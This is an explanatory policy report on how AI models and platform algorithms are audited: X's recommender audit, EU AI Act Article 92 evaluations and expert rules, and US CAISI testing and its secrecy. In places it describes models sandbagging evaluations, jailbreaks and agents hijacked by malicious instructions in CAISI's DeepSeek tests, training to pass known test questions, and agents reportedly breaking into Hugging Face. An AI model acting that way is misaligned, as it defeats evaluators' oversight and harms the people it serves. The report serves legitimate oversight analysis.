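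Musk said in 2023 that publishing the code would let anyone work out "with reasonable accuracy" what X would show users. The audit is strong evidence against that claim for the 2025 release, but weaker evidence about what X does today. Musk also said then that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public code has received only two substantial updates since its first release. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the rewritten version that X published in a separate repository in January 2026.

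### What each investigation could find, and tell

Suppose that in January 2025 X had doubled the weight its algorithm gives to replies, and that this had inadvertently spread angry political posts. Outside researchers could have detected the effect by creating test accounts and comparing their timelines before and after the change. Bekavac and Mayer cite a study of this kind that found a right-leaning bias in new accounts' timelines during the 2024 US presidential election. Researchers could publish such a result within weeks, but they could not prove its cause, because they cannot examine the weights.

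The Commission could order X to produce the old and new weights and have ECAT test the difference. The Commission would then be well placed to explain the cause, but the public might wait years for a decision and then find the weights redacted. French investigators could go further and look for messages ordering the change, which would help show whether it was deliberate, but they might not be able to reveal what they found before a trial.

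Secrecy could also hurt X. The company says the accusation of manipulation is completely false, and an expert with full access might agree. Academics who reached that conclusion could publish it at once, but the Paris judges could close the case without releasing the expert's report, and many people would go on believing the accusation.

Other regulators gain little from the confidential work. Britain's data protection authority opened an investigation of X and xAI in February 2026, but it has no automatic right to read the French file or the Commission's. It can read the audit, which lists each missing item that blocked the analysis and the question that item would answer. An investigator with legal powers could copy much of that list into a formal demand, after checking it against the code X published in January.

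## The EU AI Act: independent experts who evaluate models for the Commission

The European Commission's case against X rests on the Digital Services Act. A separate law, the EU AI Act, covers general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Developers of models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) must test them and reduce any serious risks they pose across the EU.

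The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can check a developer's work by testing the model itself. It gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people worked in the Office's evaluation unit. A unit that small will probably need outside help, and the law lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

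### From first suspicion to fine

Under the current text of *Article 92*, published by the European Commission, the AI Office can have a model evaluated if the documents it requested from the developer are insufficient to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel.

The Commission appoints up to 60 independent experts to the panel for two years at a time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the votes of a majority of members, or 31 on a full panel. The panel can ask the AI Office to obtain a developer's confidential documents if a third of its members agree, but only the member in charge of the task and two others may read them, so most members would probably vote without having seen them. Once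 the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to act on it or close it.

Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Board can advise against the evaluation but cannot veto it. The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This could save both sides work if the developer produces a test result that settles the question.

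If the AI Office still needs access to the model, the Commission sends a request stating its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, but its documents show that the developer tried only simple requests in English. The AI Office could demand access, and the Commission could appoint a virologist and an engineer to test whether translated or repeated requests get past the safeguards, and whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon.

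Neither Article 92 nor the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, 2026, set the contents of the experts' report or a deadline for it. The Commission would still need a written account to use the results against the developer. It could ask the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it, and it could open proceedings that may end in a fine.

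In those proceedings, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

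*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also fine developers for refusing access for an Article 92 evaluation, whereas developers can simply decline voluntary tests.

### As much access as an employee

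Article 92 mentions only access through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the much more specific 2026 regulation, the Commission may ask for access to the model's weights and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. It may also ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees. This amounts to the white-box access that Casper and colleagues recommended for rigorous audits.

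The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. This matters because a test with 100,000 prompts would take almost three years if the developer let through only 100 a day. Developers may not impose technical or other limits that seriously obstruct the evaluation.

Deep access matters partly because some models may "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse on a test than they could. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, gave the example of METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, a testing group, warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argued that testers could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal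 reasoning.

The Commission may also make the developer turn off any logging that would record the tests. A developer that kept the test questions could train its next model to answer them. NASA had a similar worry when it encrypted its analysis tools on Toyota's computers. Evaluators working on a developer's servers cannot easily confirm that all logging is off. Running the model on the Commission's machines would be safer, but that would require a copy of the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The regulation allows access to the weights but does not settle whether the Commission can take a copy away.

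### Choosing the experts

The Commission can find experts by publishing a call for applicants and keeping a standing list of those who qualify, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or by buying the service through public procurement.

Each expert must declare any interests that could compromise their independence. The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission, presumably because an expert who relies on repeat work may want to please it. None of these links automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission must also assess the expert's information security before appointing them.

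A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Those criteria include the ability to work objectively, so a company could raise a complaint like X's about David Chavalarias's campaign against the network. The company would have to provide evidence, and it would not be entitled to withhold the model from other experts even if its objection succeeded.

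### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026. Uuk welcomed its broad access powers and the power to turn off logging, and made seven recommendations. The final text partly met some of them.

| FLI's request in April 2026 | Final regulation in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules, including public declarations of interest and a 12-month ban on joining a developer afterwards | Requires a declaration, but has no rule on publishing it and no ban on later jobs |
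| Interim measures at any stage, expressly including models already on the market | Provides for them before proceedings open, and does not expressly mention models already on the market |
| Confidentiality for a company that complains about a developer | No specific rule |
| Clear grounds and limits for recurring penalty payments | Mentions such payments but sets no grounds or limits |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Neither |
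| Enough time for complex evaluations | No minimum length |
| Access to the model both with and without its safeguards | No explicit rule, but access can match an employee's |

The clearest change is the declaration of interest, which Uuk had criticised the draft for not requiring. The final regulation also lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt, but FLI wanted dismissal to be compulsory.

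Of the requests the Commission refused, the one for published summaries mattered most to people outside the Commission. FLI accepted that the Commission would need to redact trade secrets, and asked only for enough detail to explain what the evaluation was and how it ended. The Commission could have agreed without revealing any test questions or code.

### Who may learn the result

Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the law. It protects trade secrets and source code, except where EU law permits disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It also protects investigations, public security and classified information. A result can therefore be confidential even if it contains no trade secret, for example if publishing it would show a developer what the Commission plans to test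 next.

Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. The 2026 regulation applies the same rule to the experts. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but it could make mistakes harder to find. Barr's team could reread the Toyota code that NASA had examined, but a second team checking an Article 92 evaluation might find that the first team's data was gone and the developer had replaced the model.

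The developer under investigation learns more than the public, but only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. It then receives every document those findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not share what they read, even with their client. None of them can see the Commission's internal documents. In competition cases, the Commission lets companies see the results and method of studies it orders from outsiders. If it does the same here, a developer could challenge the experts' work in detail.

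National authorities can receive confidential information, because Article 78 does not prevent the Commission and member states from exchanging it or issuing warnings. For example, a Spanish authority investigating a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model might be unable to finish because the model's developer will not answer its questions. It can ask the AI Office for help, and the AI Office must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days. But the authority has no general right to read every evaluation, so it would need to know or guess that the AI Office held something useful.

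Regulators outside the EU can receive confidential information only under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection, much as the FDA and European drug regulators exchange trial data. Article 78 refers to "regulatory authorities", and it is uncertain whether the American and British bodies that test frontier models qualify, because they do not license or fine AI companies.

Testing methods are easier to share than results about a particular company. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office's work with other countries' AI safety institutes. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests of AI agents in the exercise's cybersecurity part. Foreign testers can learn from such a project how to measure hacking ability without learning what the AI Office found in a confidential investigation.

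The public has the weakest position. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a redacted version of its documents. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a claim or decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish anything when proceedings end, whereas the Digital Services Act requires it to publish the main content of its decisions.

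An evaluation that finds no fault may never lead to proceedings, so outsiders might never learn that it took place. Researchers would then see only the evaluations that found faults. In the antidepressant trials, by contrast, the missing results were mostly unfavourable.

### Can an expert publish afterwards?

Appointed experts cannot publish the confidential results of an evaluation without authorisation. The regulation applies the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy to them, and that duty continues after their work ends. The regulation neither gives them a right to publish later nor sets a date when the restriction expires. By contrast, the vetted researchers who study X's data under the Digital Services Act must promise to publish their results.

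An expert has more freedom to publish about methods, because the regulation does not ban this as such. A virologist who already had a technique for testing models could keep writing about it, but could not describe how it had worked on a particular developer's unreleased model or include details that revealed what the Commission was investigating. The expert's contract could restrict publication further, and the Commission's standard service contracts normally give the EU ownership of the results.

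It is much less clear what an expert may say about general lessons from an evaluation. Suppose an evaluation shows that a popular test fails whenever a model can search the web. The expert could probably repeat the experiment on a public model and publish that result, but would have to show that the paper did not rely on confidential information. A cautious academic might ask the Commission first, or drop the idea. A clause allowing experts to publish general methods after the Commission checks them would remove much of this uncertainty with little burden on developers.

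### The €9 million contract

The Commission began buying outside expertise before its enforcement powers took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a tender worth €9,080,000 for technical assistance on AI safety. The Commission divided the work into six lots, as the parts of a public contract are called:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.
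2. Offensive use of AI in cyberattacks.
3. Loss of control over AI systems.
4. Harmful manipulation of people.
5. Sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.
6. Software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

For each of the first five, contractors hold workshops to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of ability should cause concern. They then turn those scenarios into tests and write a standard procedure for reporting the results. They also brief the AI Office on new models, incidents and safeguards. On request, they run more demanding studies, such as "uplift" studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

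The CBRN lot went to a consortium led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors help with threat models, weapons expertise and test engineering. The work will last three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, for which it tries to make models misbehave.

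The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risk, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for developers on complying with the Act. It therefore knows the rules well, but may be slow to notice weaknesses in a code it helped produce.

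These contractors do not automatically become independent experts under Article 92, because building a test is different from using it to judge a particular developer. The independence rules in the 2026 regulation apply when the Commission appoints someone to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can make such appointments through procurement, so the same organisation could do both jobs, in which case it should have to pass the stricter check.

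The budget is modest. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years, to cover several organisations' staff, software and tests. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that auditing advanced AI would take hundreds of public employees, which suggests that 36 staff and these contractors will have to concentrate on a few models. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

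In a press release, the European Commission announced a call to establish an EU evaluation capacity, covering cybersecurity, that should start work in 2027. It said the capacity would strengthen outside assessment of AI models and support the AI Office (European Commission, 2026).

### Tests that only the Commission can see

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for contractors to develop evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Even if the Commission released a model's score, outsiders could not check the test that produced it.

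The argument for private tests is that a model trained on data containing a public test may reproduce answers it could not have worked out, and a developer can also train a model specifically to pass. In both cases, the score changes more than the ability it is supposed to measure. This matters even more for safety tests, because a developer may prefer a low score on dangerous knowledge and could train the model to refuse the known questions but still answer slightly different ones.

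A public list of the hardest steps in making a pathogen, with correct answers, could also help someone make one.

But a private test can contain errors that no one outside notices. Suppose it has 200 questions, and the Commission treats a score above 60% as a warning sign. A model that answers 65% of them correctly should get 130 marks. If the answer key is wrong for 20 typical questions, the model loses about 13 marks and scores 58.5%, just below the warning level. An outside virologist who could read the test might find the mistakes in an afternoon. Errors that wrongly pushed a score above 60% would be just as bad for the developer.

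Careful checking by people with access to the confidential material can catch some of these errors. SecureBio (2026) said it would carry out quality assurance for the Commission and compare models with human experts. If specialists disagree with the answer key on many questions, the key may be wrong. But reviewers who work for the same consortium may share the test writers' assumptions, so the Commission would learn more from a review by a separate team.

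Using both public and private tests would also help. The contractors must bring existing public evaluations into the Commission's framework, and SecureBio will supply established tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test. The Commission could then compare a model's scores on a widely known test and a private one of similar difficulty. If a model scored 80% on the first and 50% on the second, one likely explanation would be that it had been trained on the known questions.

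On balance, the Commission is right to keep the questions private, but it has less reason to hide everything else about a test. It could publish what ability the test measures, how many questions it has, how human experts performed and how often they disagreed with the answer key. These details would do little to help a developer train a model to pass. The tender notice leaves open whether the Commission will publish them.

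If the Commission fined a developer based on a private test, the developer would reasonably want to see the questions. The access rules could let the developer's outside technical experts read them at the Commission's premises without revealing them to the developer. This would be fairer than withholding the test, but every additional reader makes a leak more likely. The Commission may need to retire questions after using them in a contested case, and could then publish those that were not dangerous.

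### Experts with other clients

People who know how to test frontier models tend to have several clients. SecureBio had won a contract from CAISI, the US testing body, before it began work for the AI Office. According to the procurement site Find a Tender, SaferAI also won a British government contract in October 2025, worth about £64,000, to review the risk assessment methods of the UK's AI Security Institute.

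Such overlaps can spread knowledge that cannot be put in documents. If a specialist learns on one project that a testing method is unreliable, they can avoid it on the next without disclosing any company's secrets. But if the US, the UK and the EU all hire from the same small group, they could reach the same wrong conclusion for the same reason, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

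Work for AI companies creates a more direct conflict. Suppose an organisation tests a model for its developer in spring and reports no serious problem, and the Commission asks it to evaluate the same model in autumn. Reporting a flaw it missed the first time would risk both its reputation and a client. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to consider that contract but does not prohibit the appointment. Uuk also pointed out that the draft's focus on formal contracts left out research grants, free computing time and seats on advisory boards. The final list of factors is still narrow, although an expert's declaration of interest should cover such ties.

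The rules are weakest after an expert's appointment ends. Experts must remain independent only during the appointment, so one could evaluate a developer's model and join that developer a month later. Members of Google's Technical Committee must wait a year. The regulation is stricter with the outside advisers who read the Commission's file for a developer. If they take a job with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation places no equivalent duty on the Commission's own evaluators, who may have seen the model's weights.

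Qualified people are scarce, and strict rules would make the shortage worse. Uuk proposed letting experts with recent ties to developers become evaluators until August 2028, then excluding anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. FLI paired this with its proposed year-long ban on joining a developer after an appointment. A temporary exception makes sense for recruitment, but it should not let people evaluate a model they helped to build. The Commission would lose few candidates under that limit, because they could still work on other developers' models.

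Experts who also publish research need different rules. Their papers let the Commission and others judge their expertise, so a ban on publishing would drive away some of the best candidates. But someone who has written private questions about virology may unconsciously write similar ones for a public test. Having different people write the private and public questions would reduce this risk, though a small nonprofit may have only a few specialists in the subject.

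### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reported that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office had also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

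In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented incidents at AI companies as the first test of the new powers. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions often come before an evaluation, because insufficient answers are one of the two grounds for opening one.

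By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. One could be under way, since neither Article 92 nor the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to announce it.

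## The US government's model testing centre and the halt to its public reports

US federal testers lack the AI Office's power to demand access to a model. CAISI, the main US testing body, relies on voluntary agreements to see American companies' unreleased models. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its results, but new evaluations appeared the following month.

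### Testing by agreement

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025, according to NIST. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

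OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test major new models. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported. Government testers can get more access to the models than paying customers do. In one assessment, they ran American models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

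Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, CAISI also helps evaluate AI models during procurement. It draws on outside expertise for its own work. It has built private tests with universities and other federal agencies, and has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study data without its owner handing it over.

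### What CAISI published about DeepSeek

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared on September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model scored higher than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

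The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tried to divert agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks, with malicious instructions. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those based on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware inside the simulation. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

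Lutnick used the results to promote American technology. He announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so CAISI could run it on rented cloud machines without the company's cooperation. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had configured the model correctly. Two of the nine benchmarks used tasks that were not public.

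| Benchmark | Skill | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 (US) | Opus 4.6 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |

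DeepSeek V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on the public tests but scored well below it on the two private ones. Training on the public tasks could explain the gap, but the private tests also contained different kinds of problems.

To combine the results, CAISI used a method from exam scoring called item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are models. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

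*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>).

CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 800, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model was level with American models only two months old.

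CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks for which it compared costs. A report written purely to promote American AI would probably have left that out. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, later cited both evaluations as helping researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

### Executive Order 14409

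Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, in charge of developing a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. It gave them 60 days. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

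The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the parties the lead agencies must consult. CISA was also poorly prepared for its new task. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It moved the main judgement about hacking risk from a civilian laboratory towards an intelligence agency, but gave neither the power to compel a company to take part.

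### The direction to stop publishing

The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the pause in CAISI's public reports on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Outsiders know of the direction to pause only through press reports, so its exact terms are uncertain, including whether it covered every evaluation or only some.

CAISI had little stable leadership to argue against the halt. Its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, NIST's director, then took over as acting head. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, described the turnover in a letter to Lutnick and noted that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic.

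### A framework for participants only

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Policymakers expected to read the framework because the executive order had classified only the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

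Some of the framework's contents leaked. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reported, citing sources, that it covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only those that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them.

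A company would want to know such rules before handing over an unreleased model. According to Semafor, industry sources worried that firms the White House had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the review. Secrecy could therefore leave the government with fewer models to test. The leaks also left it unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner.

### The lawsuit

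On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four federal bodies for the framework. It sued them on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's main objection, that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release their products.

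In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy said it wanted the framework's text, the terms on which companies took part, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the programme, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It asked for a quick release because developers released new models every few weeks or months, so the records could soon be out of date.

The complaint also argued that the secrecy hindered safety research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, companies and independent evaluators rushed to understand what had gone wrong. They could not know whether the government's review tested for the same failure, or whether the fixes they were developing would conflict with its hidden requirements.

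The government first responded with 132 pages of records, which Protect Democracy shared with the AI researcher Gary Marcus. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) qualifies the "partly" in its title as "very partly". On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records.

The government answered the narrower request on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and refused to release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

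| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | The privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

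The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified. In August, a White House official called the framework unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the exemption may not apply. A judge could settle the matter, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by November 6.

### Reports of White House control

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. By then the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI.

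Critics feared that officials could change or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

An agency can gain money and lose independence at the same time. Secrecy makes the loss of independence harder to detect. If the testers' original report is never published, outsiders cannot compare it with the version that officials use.

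### What did the halt stop?

Evaluations continued to appear on NIST's website after June, so the Associated Press went too far when it also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

| Model | Published | CAISI's main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
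| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well below the best American models at hacking |

The centre has published five evaluations since it became CAISI, and probably a sixth, because NIST also lists an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. These evaluations all cover Chinese models. In late 2024, under its earlier name, the centre also published joint tests with its British counterpart of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Besides its published evaluations, it tests unreleased models for American companies.

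CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI also kept issuing guidance, including a draft on uplift studies that it opened for public comment until February 2027.

The clearest exception to the reported halt is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published on July 23. This was a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and shortly before the company was due to make the model's weights public.

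One test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so a real network would usually be harder to break into.

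A second test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most serious result is for a model to run code of its own choosing, which Kimi K3 never did. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

Two explanations could plausibly reconcile these publications with the reported halt. The administration may have meant to stop reports only on closed American models. Its framework excludes open models, the AI Action Plan still called for evaluations of Chinese ones, and a report that Chinese models trail American ones suits the administration politically. Alternatively, the instruction may have covered all reports, and officials may have ended or relaxed it in July.

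The publication dates don't show which explanation is right. No new evaluation appeared between early May and mid-July, but CAISI had left a longer gap the previous winter. It had also published no separate evaluation of an American model before June, so a ban on such reports would have left no visible gap. The halt may have mostly affected reports that CAISI would otherwise have begun publishing under its new agreements.

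The reports did become less informative about American models. In May, CAISI gave separate scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on each benchmark. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment mostly gives averages for the leading American models without naming them. A hospital choosing between two American models could learn something from the May report but almost nothing from the Kimi K3 assessment.

### The case for secrecy

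In its letter to Protect Democracy, the government gave legal grounds for withholding the records, including a warning of "grave damage to national security", but did not explain in detail how the damage would happen. There is still a good practical case for keeping at least some of the material secret.

Published results on models' hacking ability could help attackers. Criminals would learn from a ranking which model is most worth stealing or jailbreaking. A more detailed report could show that a model is good at getting into a network but poor at staying hidden, so an attacker would know where to add human skill. The danger is greatest before release, while defenders are still fixing the flaws the model can find.

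Detailed results could also reveal the government's methods. The NSA may base its tests on real attacks or on software flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about, and publishing the tasks could expose that knowledge. As with the European Commission's private tests, a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to pass. A foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials most.

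The list of trusted partners is sensitive as well. The government argued that it came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. A spy seeking a model before its release could use the list to find the partner with the weakest security. Finally, unwelcome publicity could drive companies out of voluntary testing.

These arguments justify hiding the test tasks, and probably the partners' names, at least until the models are on general sale. They are weaker reasons for withholding overall scores after release. American and British officials issued a public warning about Kimi K3 days before it was due to become available for download. They said it could attack a small, poorly defended network on its own and that its safeguards did not prevent this. They presumably judged that the warning would help defenders more than attackers, and the same reasoning could apply to an American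 model already on sale.

The case for secrecy is weakest for the framework's basic procedures. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how a company can challenge a decision or which law authorises the review. De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, accepted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that some technical details should stay classified, but argued that secrecy should not cover the existence, length or outcome of a review. De Mooy proposed publishing the number of models reviewed each year and promptly telling the public, with reasons, whenever a review leads to restrictions. Export rules for computer hardware already combine public thresholds with classified methods.

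### What critics asked for

Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on June 26, after the first reports of the halt, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" because openly available findings help other researchers and the wider AI industry. He did not object to the security agencies' new role. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted it to work with CAISI. His request is compatible with a classified test and a public summary of the same model.

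Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint. In a letter of August 13, he objected that CAISI no longer reported whether Chinese models repeated propaganda or censored their answers (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked Lutnick to explain the leadership changes, the reported block on publication and the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements.

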